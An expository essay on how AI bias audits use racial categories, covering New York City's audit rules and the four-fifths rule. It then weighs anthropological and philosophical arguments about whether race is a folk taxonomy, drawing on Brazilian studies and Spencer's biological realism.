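# Race as a Folk Taxonomy and the Demographic Categories Used in AI Bias Audits

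## How a bias audit uses demographic labels, and the argument against fixing them

A bias audit tests whether an AI system's outcomes or errors differ between demographic groups. The system might screen job applications, decide who gets credit, or estimate the chance that a defendant will commit another crime. The groups are often races, ethnic groups and sexes, and auditors commonly take them from a government form. Many anthropologists hold that the races on such forms are a folk taxonomy, a system of named categories that members of a society learn and use in ordinary life, rather than a scientific classification. If they are right, it is unclear what an audit measures. An auditor who finds that a hiring program passes over members of one race may have found an injustice, or only a pattern in how one society sorts people.

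New York City law requires bias audits of hiring software. Under the rules in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The rules also specify the calculations, so they are a convenient guide to how an audit works.

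### The steps of an audit

The auditor chooses the groups to compare, labels each person as a member of one of them, compares the groups' outcomes, and judges whether any gap is large enough to matter. In New York, the law requires auditors to use the sex, race and ethnicity categories of the EEO-1, a form on which US employers report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government. The auditor compares the sexes, the racial and ethnic groups, and the combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

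A system that never receives anyone's race can still need this kind of test. The best-known example is COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Race was not among its inputs, but outside analysts found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones. Others have contested that finding on scientific grounds. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) uses the case to argue that deleting race from a system's data makes a racial gap harder to see but does not remove it, because other facts about a person correlate with race.

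Almost every proposed method for detecting unfairness needs data on who belongs to which group, as Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) point out in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*. Companies often lack this data. European privacy law allows them to collect information on race only under strict conditions, and company lawyers elsewhere tend to advise against asking for it. To show the harm this can cause, Andrus and Villeneuve cite the Covid-19 pandemic, when most state and local authorities in the United States often failed to record patients' race. The particular vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latino communities stayed largely hidden until the records improved.

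### The measures

Suppose a company uses a program to pick applicants for interviews, and the applicants are divided into groups A, B and C.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 300 | 60% | 1.00 |
| B | 300 | 135 | 45% | 0.75 |
| C | 200 | 120 | 60% | 1.00 |

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the program selects:

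$$\text{selection rate} = \frac{\text{number selected from the group}}{\text{number of applicants from the group}}$$

Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

For B, the impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Each group is compared with the group that does best, which need not be the majority. In one of New York's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Because the tool scores applicants without selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample and compares those shares. Hispanic applicants have the highest share, and white applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58.

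The usual threshold in the United States is the four-fifths rule, which comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), the agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination. Under the rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 is generally a sign of adverse impact, the legal term for a selection procedure that disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone meant it to. B's ratio of 0.75 fails the test. If the program had selected 144 of B's applicants, nine more than it did, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8 and B would have passed.

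The EEOC's four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb with exceptions. A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, while a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and could easily be due to chance. In the invented case, the gap of 15 percentage points between A and B is about four times its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation in a pool that large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the pool had only 200 people and the rates were the same (60 of 100 from A, 27 of 60 from B, 24 of 40 from C), B's ratio would still be 0.75, but the gap would be only about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

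When a group is small, one selection can change its impact ratio substantially. In another of New York's examples, a program that screens résumés selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.789, the only one below 0.8 in the example. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The city lets an auditor leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the auditor must give a reason, and the summary must still include the category's numbers and selection rate.

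According to guidance from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city's law requires employers to have the audit done but does not require them to do anything in particular about a bad ratio. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

The federal basis for the four-fifths rule is in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the rest of the government from within the US Justice Department, concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. In its view, unequal results matter as evidence of intentional discrimination and create liability only when that evidence is strong. The EEOC has proposed to rescind the guidelines. Its agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree. Experts whom Maurer (2026) consulted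 for *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* still advised employers to keep checking for adverse impact. This dispute is about what a gap between groups proves in law, and rescinding the guidelines would not settle whether the groups themselves are real.

Researchers in machine learning usually state these comparisons as probabilities. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ when the system selects a person, and $G$ for the person's group. Demographic parity holds between A and B if

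$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

and it holds overall if the same is true of every pair of groups. This is just an impact ratio of 1 for everyone, so the four-fifths rule amounts to demographic parity with a margin of tolerance.

Equal opportunity is a different standard. It brings in a further variable, $Y$, which records whether the person really has the quality that the system is looking for. Here $Y=1$ means that the applicant would do the job well. The standard is that people who would do the job well have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to:

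$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A, Y=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B, Y=1)$$

The same decisions can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose that 350 of A's applicants would do the job well, along with 150 of B's and 140 of C's, and that the program selected 280, 120 and 112 of these people. That is 80% in every group, so the program satisfies equal opportunity exactly. But it fails demographic parity, because it still selects 60% of all applicants in A and 45% of those in B.

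A defender of the program would point out that 70% of A's applicants were suitable and only half of B's. A critic would ask how suitability was measured. If $Y$ comes from past managers' ratings of their staff, and those managers underrated people from B, then the test relies on biased ratings, and testing for equal opportunity will not reveal the bias.

### What an audit holds fixed

Researchers in this literature often question $Y$ but pay much less attention to $G$, although it appears in both formulas. Benthall and Haynes complain that researchers on fairness in machine learning usually treat the group label as an accurate, ready-made attribute of the person, and seldom ask who assigned it or why the law protects that group.

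An auditor can hold three things fixed about $G$: the list of categories (here A, B and C), the boundaries between them, and the method of assigning actual people to them. The list and the rules for who belongs to each category together make up a classification scheme.

Lists of racial and ethnic groups differ even between closely related documents. The EEOC's 1978 guidelines have five groups and include Pacific Islanders in the Asian group. New York's worked examples have seven, with one category for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders and another for people of two or more races. The group assigned to an applicant from Samoa would therefore depend on which list the auditor used.

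A category's boundaries can change while its name stays the same. If some applicants in the hiring case have one parent from A and one from B, the audit needs a rule for classifying them, and the choice of rule can change the ratio. One such rule is hypodescent, which assigns a child of mixed ancestry to the lower-status group. The US version was the one-drop rule, under which any African ancestry made a person Black. Benthall and Haynes recount that the US census counted people of mixed ancestry as "mulatto" in several decades before 1930, when it dropped that category for the last time and adopted the one-drop rule. This changed how the census classified people of the same ancestry.

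As for assignment, Andrus and Villeneuve describe three methods in common use:

- Self-classification, in which a person ticks a box on a fixed list. This probably gives the most accurate labels, but many people decline to answer, so the data have holes.
- Labelling by someone else, who works from a photograph, a text or some other record. What this captures is observed race, the race that other people take a person to be. The data are more complete and less accurate, and paying the labellers is expensive.
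- Inference, in which a statistical model guesses the label from other information about the person. It is cheap and very common, and it carries the greatest risk of error when auditors use it alone.

These methods can classify the same person differently. The best one depends partly on the purpose of the audit. If a landlord discriminates on sight, for example, the relevant race is the one the landlord sees.

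The COMPAS dispute shows how easily this step escapes notice. The analysts took each defendant's race from the records of the Broward County Sheriff's Office in Florida, which classified people as Black, white, Hispanic, Asian or Native American and marked 343 cases as "Other". Benthall and Haynes observe that in the long argument that followed about the program and the mathematics of its errors, hardly anyone asked how the sheriff's office had assigned these labels. They want every racial label in a dataset to include a note of who assigned it, when, and in what circumstances.

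In New York's résumé example, the program assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. The auditor must report their number but leaves them out of every rate and ratio.

Criticisms of audits often treat the list of categories, the boundaries between them and the assignment of people to them as one issue, although an auditor can fix one and leave another open. A form may let people choose their own category but offer only seven. That might satisfy someone who objects to the sheriff's guesses, but it would not satisfy someone who objects to the seven categories.

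### The inheritance argument

The most far-reaching criticism concerns where the categories come from, and it relies on the difference between a folk taxonomy and a natural kind. Members of a natural kind share properties because of how nature is, whatever anyone calls them. Gold is the usual example because every sample has the same atomic structure. "Weed" belongs to a folk taxonomy. Gardeners in one place may agree about which plants are weeds, but no botanical property unites those plants, and some of them are grown as crops in other countries.

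Other groupings, called social kinds, exist because people and institutions treat their members in certain ways. Money and citizens are both social kinds. A banknote is worth ten dollars because people accept it as payment, not because of any chemical property.

The inheritance argument is that audits built on folk categories share the defects of those categories. Set out step by step, it runs:

1. Racial categories are a folk taxonomy.
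2. Bias audits take their categories from this taxonomy and hold them fixed.
3. What an auditor measures in folk categories is nothing real beyond the folk scheme.

Therefore bias audits report a local scheme and not unfairness.

Someone who accepts the inheritance argument can agree that the hiring program selected 135 of the 300 people in B, but would object to treating the impact ratio of 0.75 as a fact about injustice. An auditor could sort the same 1,000 applicants by star sign and compute twelve selection rates. One sign would have the lowest rate, possibly with an impact ratio below 0.8, but few people would conclude that the company had wronged applicants born under that sign. The ratio would only describe how the program's choices were distributed across groups that reflect no real differences. According to the inheritance argument, the same is true of race, which seems different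 only to people who grew up with racial categories.

Premise 1 needs evidence from anthropology, and premise 2 needs evidence of what auditors do with lists, boundaries and labels. Premise 3 is philosophical, and the argument depends on it most, because the other two establish only that audits use folk categories. The conclusion follows only if a folk category cannot also pick out something real, such as a social kind, and philosophers disagree about what makes a category real.

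Benthall and Haynes make only part of the argument. They hold that racial categories are political in origin and unstable over time, and that a racial label should not be treated as "ground truth" about a person because it records how the person was classified at a particular time and place. This supports premises 1 and 2. But they also call race a social fact that marks a person's place in an unequal society and affects their chances in life. On their view, racial statistics have plenty to measure, which contradicts premise 3. Their concerns lead instead to two weaker conclusions.

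The first weaker conclusion is that an audit's findings do not carry over to other places and times. Benthall and Haynes give the example of a person of European ancestry who becomes Hispanic by moving from Latin America to the United States. They also cite research by Loveman on Latin America, where countries with a history of slavery commonly use a Black category and countries without that history organise their societies more around who is Indigenous. If the company in the hiring case used its program abroad, there might be no group corresponding to B, or a group with the same name but different members. The ratio of 0.75 could be a good measure of unfairness in the city where the auditor found it, but it would not show what the program would do elsewhere. The same caution applies to comparisons with an audit from thirty years earlier if the boundaries between groups have moved since.

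The second weaker conclusion is that audits reify the categories, meaning that they treat a human classification as a fixed fact of nature and so help to keep it in place. In every audit, people choose a category from a list or someone else assigns them one, and the published results present the list as the natural way to divide a population. Benthall and Haynes see a precedent in US civil rights law, which adopted the categories that earlier governments had used to segregate people and needed the census to keep counting by them in order to enforce equal treatment. This conclusion is about an audit's effects, so it could be true even if every ratio measured unfairness accurately.

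Benthall and Haynes recognise that giving up the categories would not solve the problem. A system that ignores race will still learn existing inequalities from its data and reproduce them in decisions about jobs or loans, and such unequal treatment is part of what keeps racial groups apart. They present this as a dilemma for designers, who cannot measure the inequality without counting by race and so reinforcing the categories.

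## Race as a folk taxonomy in anthropology

The inheritance argument starts from the premise that racial categories are a folk taxonomy. Anthropologists have studied folk taxonomies most closely in the names people give to plants and animals. That work helps show what the premise implies, because researchers can compare the folk classifications with those of biologists.

### Folk names for plants and animals

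In *Folk Taxonomies and Biological Classification* (1966), Brent Berlin, Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven compared plant names in Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, with botanical species. Some names covered more than one species, some matched a single species exactly, and other species had several names. Speakers drew the finest distinctions among the plants that mattered most to them. They had five names for kinds of the common bean, a major local crop that botanists treat as one species.

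Some researchers hold that folk taxonomies share a set of ranks, usually five. The top rank is the "unique beginner", a very broad category such as plant. It is followed by life forms such as tree, generics such as maple, and then specifics and varietals, whose names need two or more words. Children learn the generic names first, and people use them most. Other researchers doubt that these ranks exist. Intermediate levels are often missing, Aristotle's zoology shows no such ranks, and the folk taxonomy of ancient Rome would need at least eight. Folk taxonomies can also cover things other than plants and animals. In 1961, Charles Frake described a folk classification of diseases on the Philippine island of Mindanao.

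The Tzeltal names that match a botanical species matter most for premise 1. People learn these names from other speakers, as they learn all the rest, yet a botanist would pick out the same plants. A category can therefore belong to a folk taxonomy and still mark a division in nature. Supporting premise 1 requires evidence both that societies sort people by different rules and that those rules do not follow a division in human biology.

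### Race in the United States and Brazil

Anthropologists often compare the United States with Brazil, because both countries have a history of European settlement and African slavery. In *Mixed Blood* (1995), the psychologist Jefferson Fish made the comparison with his own family. He had invited his daughter, who was living in Rio de Janeiro, and her Brazilian boyfriend to speak to his class. When he asked each of them whether they were Black, his daughter said yes and her boyfriend, whose skin was darker than hers, said no.

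They were using different rules. Fish is white and his wife is Black, so the American rule of hypodescent makes their daughter Black. In Brazil she is a *morena*, one of many *tipos*, or types, that describe how a person looks. Her boyfriend considered himself a *mulato* and not a *preto*, the darkest type. Fish describes the main types in Salvador, a city in the state of Bahia, for people of African and European appearance (the terms here are the feminine forms):

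| Type | Features |
|---|---|
| *Loura* | Light skin, straight blond hair, blue or green eyes, narrow nose, thin lips |
| *Branca* | Light skin, any hair except tight curls, nose not broad, lips not thick |
| *Morena* | Tan skin, wavy or curly brown or black hair, nose not narrow, lips not thin |
| *Mulata* | Like a *morena*, but with tight curls and a slightly darker range of colours |
| *Preta* | Dark brown skin, tight curls, broad nose, thick lips |

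Brazilians do not ordinarily divide this list into white and Black. According to Fish, if they had to, they would draw the line between *morena* and *mulata*, while Americans judging only by looks would draw it between *branca* and *morena*. Some types fall outside the sequence. A *sarará* has light skin, blue or green eyes, tight blond or red curls, a broad nose and thick lips, and people in Salvador consider a *sarará* neither Black nor white.

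The American and Brazilian systems carry different information. An American label reveals how people classify someone's parents but very little about the person's appearance. If a couple whom Americans call Black have several children, some may be lighter than either parent and others darker, but Americans will call them all Black. In Brazil, the same children could belong to several types. Fish compares race to the avocado, which Americans eat in salads and call a vegetable, and Brazilians eat with sugar and call a fruit. An avocado taken from New York to Rio changes its folk category but is otherwise the same, and Fish's daughter likewise changes racial category when she makes that trip.

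Fish offers an anecdote and a list of terms. The anthropologist Marvin Harris, whom *Multiracial Identities in the United States* credits with coining "hypodescent" in 1964, contributed much to the fieldwork behind the comparison. In the early 1960s, Harris and his colleague Conrad Kottak had found that Brazilians classify full siblings by different racial terms when the siblings look different, and that siblings can belong to opposite categories if the contrast is sharp enough. This is strong evidence against a rule of descent, which would put full siblings in the same category because they have the same ancestors.

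Economic status also affects racial classification in Brazil. *Referential Ambiguity in the Calculus of Brazilian Racial Identity* (Harris, 1970) cites the saying "money whitens" and earlier observations that Brazilians tend to use similar racial terms for people of similar economic standing, even when they look different.

Brazilians largely agreed on how racial categories ranked, even though the boundaries between them were loose. A 1961 review of the Brazilian census had attributed the blurred line between white and non-white to the absence of a barrier of prejudice. In *Racial Identity in Brazil*, Harris (1964) rejected that explanation, citing field studies in which Brazilians ranked an ideal white type at the top, an ideal Black type at the bottom, and intermediate types in between. Brazilians in these studies also held demeaning beliefs about the intelligence and honesty of Black people.

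The Brazilian sociologist Oracy Nogueira explained how prejudice can work without firm boundaries by distinguishing prejudice of origin from prejudice of mark, as Osorio (2003) recounts in *O sistema classificatório de “cor ou raça” do IBGE*. Prejudice of origin predominated in the United States of the 1950s, where one known Black ancestor was enough to exclude a person who looked entirely white. Under prejudice of mark, which predominates in Brazil, disadvantage grows with the number of visible African features, and money or education can partly offset it. Nogueira intended these as ideal types and thought real societies mix them.

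Osorio adds an invented case in which classification varies within Brazil. Identical twins with looks on the border between brown and white grow up apart. In Salvador everyone regards one twin as white, while in a small town of German settlers in the south the neighbours call the other Black. Osorio argues that a survey should record the twins differently because it needs to capture how local people see each twin.

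### The number of Brazilian categories

In his 1970 study, Harris showed 100 Brazilians a standard deck of facial drawings and recorded the racial terms they used. He found a high degree of what he called referential ambiguity, meaning that people disagreed on which term went with which face. He thought the disagreement extended beyond a few hard cases, since people in the same community knew different sets of terms, applied the same term on different occasions, and disagreed about how terms contrasted with one another. An individual had no single racial identity that everyone else recognised. Baran (2007), in *Girl, You Are Not Morena. We Are Negras!*, notes that this line of research found hundreds of categories in some cases.

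Harris's result makes it hard to call Brazilian race a folk taxonomy, because the members of a society are supposed to share one, and he doubted that Brazilians had a shared code at all.

A much larger study gives a different impression. In 1976 Brazil's statistics agency let respondents to a national household survey describe their colour in their own words before it asked them to choose from the official list, which at the time consisted of white, black, brown (*parda*) and yellow. Osorio reports that they gave 136 different terms. Writers on Brazil often cite this variety, but most of the terms were very rare. The four official terms and three others (*morena*, *morena clara* and *clara*, roughly "brown", "light brown" and "fair") accounted for 95% of the answers, which leaves 5% for the remaining 129. Later surveys found almost the same concentration:

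| Survey | Answers that used one of the four official terms | Answers that used one of the seven common terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1976, national | 57% | 95% |
| 1995, by the polling firm Datafolha | 50% | 94% |
| 1998, six metropolitan areas | 70% | 94% |

In a 2008 study of five states and the Federal District, the statistics agency IBGE again found that 95% of respondents used *moreno*, *negro* or one of the official categories, which by then numbered five.

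A short list of terms can still have uncertain boundaries. In 1976 a third of respondents called themselves *morena*, the most popular term outside the official list. When these people had to choose an official category, about 64% chose brown, 25% white and 9% black. *Who are the whites?* (Harris, Gomes Consorte and colleagues, 1993) tested a census question that offered *morena* as an option. The share of people who identified as mixed rose substantially, and the shares who identified as white or black fell. The paper concluded that it is a mistake to impose the rigid two- or three-way divisions used in the United States on the rest of the Americas. Osorio is more favourable to the official list, arguing that people can place themselves on it even if they dislike some of its words, and that it is good enough for studying inequality.

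Dengah, Gilmore and colleagues (2019), in *Cultural Models of Raça*, asked 34 Brazilians to identify and sort the faces in Harris's drawings, and then reanalysed his original data. They used cultural consensus analysis, a statistical method that estimates from the pattern of agreement between people whether they share a common model. Both datasets showed structured, coherent models of race. The new sample is small, but the reanalysis of Harris's 100 participants does not depend on it, and it suggests that Harris mistook a varied vocabulary for the lack of a shared scheme.

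Interviewers and respondents in Brazil agree more often on some racial categories than on others. *Racial ambiguity among the Brazilian population* (Telles, 2002) found that in a 1995 national survey they agreed on white, brown or black 79% of the time, and more consistently about lighter people than about darker ones. The 2008 study let interviewers and respondents use their own words. According to figures in *Democratizing the access to college education* (Teixeira, 2018), interviewers in São Paulo state agreed with 92% of the respondents who called themselves white, but with only 22% of those who called themselves *morena*.

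### Gil-White's objection

All these studies assume that the words people apply to faces reveal how they think about race. Francisco Gil-White challenged that assumption in *Sorting is not Categorization* (2001). Many researchers had concluded that Brazilians reason about race quite differently from Americans, and he thought this was premature.

His argument depends on the difference between recognising a member of a category and knowing what makes someone a member. Suppose a researcher asks people to pick out the grandmothers from a pile of photographs. They will go by grey hair and wrinkles and disagree about many of the pictures, and some will change their minds the next day. Everyone involved knows that a grandmother is the mother of a parent, but the photographs don't show who meets that definition. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the answers that "grandmother" is a vague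 category defined by hair colour.

Gil-White holds that appearance seems to be evidence of membership in a racial or ethnic category rather than what defines it. If so, a Brazilian who hesitates over a drawing may be unsure of the pictured person's ancestry but clear about what determines the person's category. Americans might hesitate over the same drawings. Harris's method could not distinguish a fuzzy concept from a firm one applied with too little information, so Brazilian and American categories may still be much alike.

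Gil-White blamed the choice of method on confusion about two terms, "emic" and "etic". Anthropologists took them from linguistics, where phonetics describes every sound a speaker makes and phonemics describes the sound differences that matter to speakers of a particular language. An emic account of race uses the distinctions that members of a society themselves make, and an etic account uses the analyst's. A standard deck of faces is an etic instrument, because the researcher decides how the faces differ. The results show only how Brazilians apply their own words to the researcher's faces, though the use of local words can make them seem emic. To discover the rule behind the words, a researcher has to ask about cases in which looks and ancestry conflict.

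In *To Be or Not to Be (Black or Multiracial or White)*, Chen, de Paula Couto and colleagues (2017) showed people in the United States and Brazil pictures of multiracial children and told them that the child's parents were both Black, both white, or one of each. If Brazilians defined race by descent and used looks only as a clue, they should have classified the child differently after learning about the parents. The information influenced the Americans but had no effect on the Brazilians, who went by the child's appearance.

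In a second experiment, Brazilians classified faces mostly by skin tone, while Americans gave more weight to other facial features. A third experiment tested whether people adjust the boundary to protect a hierarchy. Some participants read about social change that favoured Black people before they classified a series of portraits. According to *Black, white or multicultural* (2017), a summary from the University of Utah, Americans who generally supported status hierarchies then classified more of the portraits as Black, but Brazilians with similar attitudes did not.

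Chen's first experiment is the best direct evidence against Gil-White's suggestion that the two systems are alike. A defender of Gil-White could reply that Brazilians normally hear race and colour mentioned together, as in the census question on "colour or race", so the participants may have taken the question to be about colour and could still use an idea of descent on other occasions.

Baran's fieldwork partly supports this reply. In 2003 teachers in Belmonte, a town in southern Bahia, began to tell their pupils that anyone who was not purely white was *negro*, a position close to one that Brazil's Black movements had long promoted as a source of pride and solidarity. One 14-year-old protested that she was *morena*, and a classmate told her that both of them were *negras*. Baran found that children and adults in the town accepted parts of the new doctrine and rejected others. He concluded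 that neither Harris's picture of many shifting, appearance-based categories nor the critics' picture of two rigid, descent-based categories fitted what he saw, because both ways of thinking were present in the same classroom.

The Brazilian scheme has continued to change. Freeman, Telles and Goldberg (2024), in *The changing relationship between racial identity and skin color in Brazil*, analysed six surveys from 2010 to 2023 in which interviewers rated the skin colour of 8,804 respondents. The share who identified as Black rose from 10.6% to 20.5%, even though interviewers rated more people as light-skinned by the end. Among people with medium skin, the estimated chance of identifying as Black rose from 8% to 31%. Skin tones cannot have changed that much in 13 years, so the boundary between brown and Black must have moved.

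Freeman and colleagues think that growing Black consciousness and racial quotas in universities and public employment may explain the shift. The quota laws also bear on Gil-White's argument because they require commissions to check whether a candidate's declared race matches the candidate's appearance. In this setting at least, Brazilian institutions treat appearance as the test of membership, not merely as a clue to ancestry.

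### Race and human biological variation

The evidence from Brazil supports the claim that racial schemes are local, but it does not by itself show that none of them matches a natural division. One society's scheme could match such a division even if another's does not.

The American Association of Physical Anthropologists states that race "does not provide an accurate representation of human biological variation" and never did (AAPA, 2019). It denies that humans fall into distinct continental types or racial genetic clusters, and traces the Western concept of race to European colonialism and oppression. It also describes race as a social reality. The association, which has since changed its name to the American Association of Biological Anthropologists, reports that its executive committee accepted the statement unanimously (AABA, 2019).

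The American Anthropological Association's *AAA Statement on Race* (1998) similarly rejects the view of races as natural and separate divisions of the species. The association's executive board believed that most anthropologists agreed with the statement, but added that it did not reflect a consensus of all members. In *Philosophical aspects of the ‘AAA Statement on "Race"’*, the philosopher Naomi Zack notes that the statement denies that race determines culture or psychology, but objects that it never explicitly rejects racial essentialism, the theory that distinct biological traits determine a person's race and cause other racial traits.

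The association had already urged the US government in September 1997 to phase out the term "race" in federal data (Overbey, 1998, *AAA Recommends Race be Scrapped Suggests New Government Categories*). The government kept the term, and New York's bias audits now take their categories from a federal form.

Anthropologists hold this position partly because the visible traits Americans treat as racial do not vary together. Fish points out that dark-skinned people can be tall and lanky, like the Masai of East Africa, or very short, and that light-skinned people also vary in build. A society could just as reasonably divide humanity into lanky and rounded races and treat skin colour as a minor difference within each. The eyelid fold that Americans associate with Asians also occurs among the indigenous peoples of South America. Most people in northern Europe, East Asia and central Africa fit one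 of the three traditional racial types, but most people in South Asia, North Africa and the Pacific islands do not.

Genetic research gives another reason to treat race as a folk taxonomy. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Genetics and ‘race’* reports that any two people are 99.9% genetically identical, and that about 95% of the remaining variation lies within so-called racial groups, with only 5% between them.

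A simple example shows what that 5% means. Suppose that there are two groups of equal size, A and B, and that 60% of the copies of some gene in A are of a certain variant, compared with 40% in B. Geneticists can measure variation as the probability that two copies picked at random are different. Within either group this is $H_S = 2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$. In the combined population, where half of all copies are of this variant, it is $H_T = 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.50$. The share of variation that lies between the groups is

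$$F_{ST} = \frac{H_T - H_S}{H_T} = \frac{0.50 - 0.48}{0.50} = 0.04$$

This is 4%, close to the commission's figure. The gene is a poor guide to a person's group, because someone who guessed from it alone would be right only 60% of the time.

Despite this figure, genes can carry information about ancestry, because many weak clues can add up to a strong one. Suppose there are 100 independent genes with the same pattern. Each person has two copies of each gene, or 200 in all. A member of A will have about 120 copies of the variants that are more common in A, and a member of B will have about 80, give or take about 7 in each case. Someone who guessed A for any count above 100 would be right more than 99% of the time, even though only 4% of the variation lies between the groups.

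Commercial ancestry tests rely on this effect. Osorio accepts that geneticists can use DNA to identify the broad regions where a person's ancestors lived, but he denies that these regional groups are the races that societies recognise. One company's test had four groups when he was writing, with more planned as its technology improved. The geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza suggested that classifying races by genetic similarity might produce thousands of races, as many as there are languages. Genetic data can support several of these levels of detail, but they provide no basis for singling out the one that matches a census form.

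Racial classification also follows different rules from DNA testing. Osorio cites a study that found African, European and indigenous ancestry among white Brazilians, and he observes that their African ancestry neither made them Black in Brazil nor exposed them to discrimination. He remarks that no doorman has ever asked for a laboratory report before sending someone to the service entrance. Fish's daughter would get the same DNA test result in New York and Rio, but her race would differ between the two cities.

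### The strength of premise 1

Two parts of premise 1 are well supported. The first is that racial schemes differ between societies. In Chen's first experiment, people from two countries applied different rules to the same kind of picture with the same information about the parents. The second is that familiar racial categories do not follow from human genetic variation, even though ancestry leaves genetic traces. Both parts would hold even if Gil-White were right that Brazilians define race by descent, because the two countries would still draw their boundaries in different places, and a rule of descent such as hypodescent would still be a social convention.

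The evidence is less clear on how differently Brazilians and Americans think about race. Chen's results point to a real difference, while Baran's suggest that one community can hold both ideas of race at once. The contrast may also be weakening. Freeman and colleagues note that some scholars see Brazil becoming more biracial and race-conscious as the United States becomes more multiracial and fluid.

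The words "folk" and "taxonomy" are both open to question. *Tahitian Words for Race and Class* compares Tahitian racial terms with Brazilian ones and finds that a model based on continuous quantities fits them better than one that gives each term a fixed set of distinguishing features. On that account, Brazilian race words are more like "warm" and "hot" than like "maple" and "oak". They would still be a local scheme that people learn, which is all the inheritance argument requires, but an auditor who turned them into separate categories would be adding boundaries that speakers do not use.

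Scientists and governments, as well as ordinary people, helped create these "folk" categories. AAPA (1996), an earlier statement by the physical anthropologists, traces popular ideas of race to the scientific theories of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Osorio suggests that more Brazilians used the official terms spontaneously in 1998 than in 1976 partly because published statistics had made those terms familiar. If he is right, official categories can influence the folk taxonomy they came from.

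Agreement among specialists is more recent and less complete than the official statements might suggest. In a 1985 survey reported by Lieberman and Reynolds, 181 of 365 physical anthropologists agreed that there are biological races within the human species, and 148 disagreed. The 1998 and 2019 statements match the view of the 148. But Adams and Pilloud (2022), who also surveyed biological anthropologists, write that the field still has little agreement about what race means or how to use the concept. Part of that disagreement is philosophical, because someone can deny that races are biological divisions and still hold that they are real in another sense.

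## What it means for a racial category to be real

Premise 3 of the inheritance argument says that an auditor who uses folk categories measures nothing real beyond the folk scheme. This is false if racial categories also pick out something real. Philosophers disagree about whether they do, and what group B's impact ratio of 0.75 would measure depends on which view is correct.

### Races as biological populations

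In *How to Be a Biological Racial Realist*, Spencer (2019) argues that at least one ordinary American use of "race" refers to a real biological division. This is the use on official forms, which follow standards set by the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The OMB's 1997 standard listed five races: American Indian, Asian, Black, Pacific Islander and white. It treated Hispanic as an ethnicity whose members could belong to any race.

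Spencer begins by arguing that Americans leave the exact meaning of the race terms on forms to experts, as most people do with "DNA". At least 80% of Arab Americans ticked "white" on the 2000 census, which makes sense if they were trying to use the word as the OMB does. In focus groups for the Census Bureau, participants disagreed about what race was and asked for definitions.

The OMB's definitions fail if readers take them literally. The OMB defined a Black person as someone with origins in any of the Black racial groups of Africa, but all humans descend from dark-skinned people who lived there, so everyone would qualify. Spencer concludes that the race terms name particular groups rather than describe them.

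Spencer uses genetics to find out which groups the OMB's racial terms name. Noah Rosenberg and colleagues analysed DNA from 1,048 people in 52 ethnic groups, using a program that sorts people by genetic similarity into as many clusters as the researcher requests. When they requested five, it produced clusters of Africans, Eurasians, East Asians, Oceanians and Native Americans. Spencer identifies these with the OMB's five races. He counts something as biologically real if it is useful and justified in a successful programme of biological research, and he thinks the five populations meet that standard.

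He also cites two studies that used DNA to predict the race people reported. The predictions were right for 98.8% of 1,773 college students and 99.8% of 2,657 adults. Almost all the students were Asian, Black or white, and all the adults were Black or white, so neither study is a real test of the American Indian and Pacific Islander categories.

The main scientific objection is to the choice of five clusters. Kaplan (2024), in *Race and Racialized Populations*, points out that going from four clusters to five captures little more information than going from three to four. The results also depend on who is in the sample. Africa contains more genetic variation than the rest of the world combined, and some samples with more Africans, when divided into seven clusters, yield five within Africa and two for everyone else. Spencer replies that about 70% of the worldwide clustering studies reproduce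 his five populations, including one with 5,795 people from 267 ethnic groups. The pattern is therefore not an accident of one dataset, but this does not show that five is a better number than four or seven.

In *Race as a Regulatory Kind*, Brewer (2025) also argues that the reasoning is circular, because researchers single out the five-cluster result for its resemblance to the census categories and then treat that resemblance as evidence for the categories. This objection applies better to the choice of five clusters than to the sorting, since the program sorts people by their genes without using their census answers.

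Jackson (2022), in *The Perils of Polysemy*, objects that Spencer merges three activities with different purposes. Geneticists study DNA from around the world to trace migrations and find the causes of disease. The OMB classifies US residents so that the government can run programmes and enforce laws, and it has repeatedly refused to define its categories genetically. Ordinary people talk about race for many other reasons. Jackson would ask how people should use the word "race" in a given setting, given their aims there, instead of asking "What is race?"

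If Spencer is right, premise 3 fails, because an audit by race compares populations that differ in ancestry. But this would not give an auditor much reason to make the comparison. Spencer says his theory leaves open whether the races differ in any socially important trait. Brewer mentions the ability to digest milk in adulthood, which is heritable and clusters geographically, although nobody considers lactose-tolerant people a race. An auditor could compute an impact ratio for lactose-tolerant applicants, but the ratio would not measure unfairness just because the category is biologically real.

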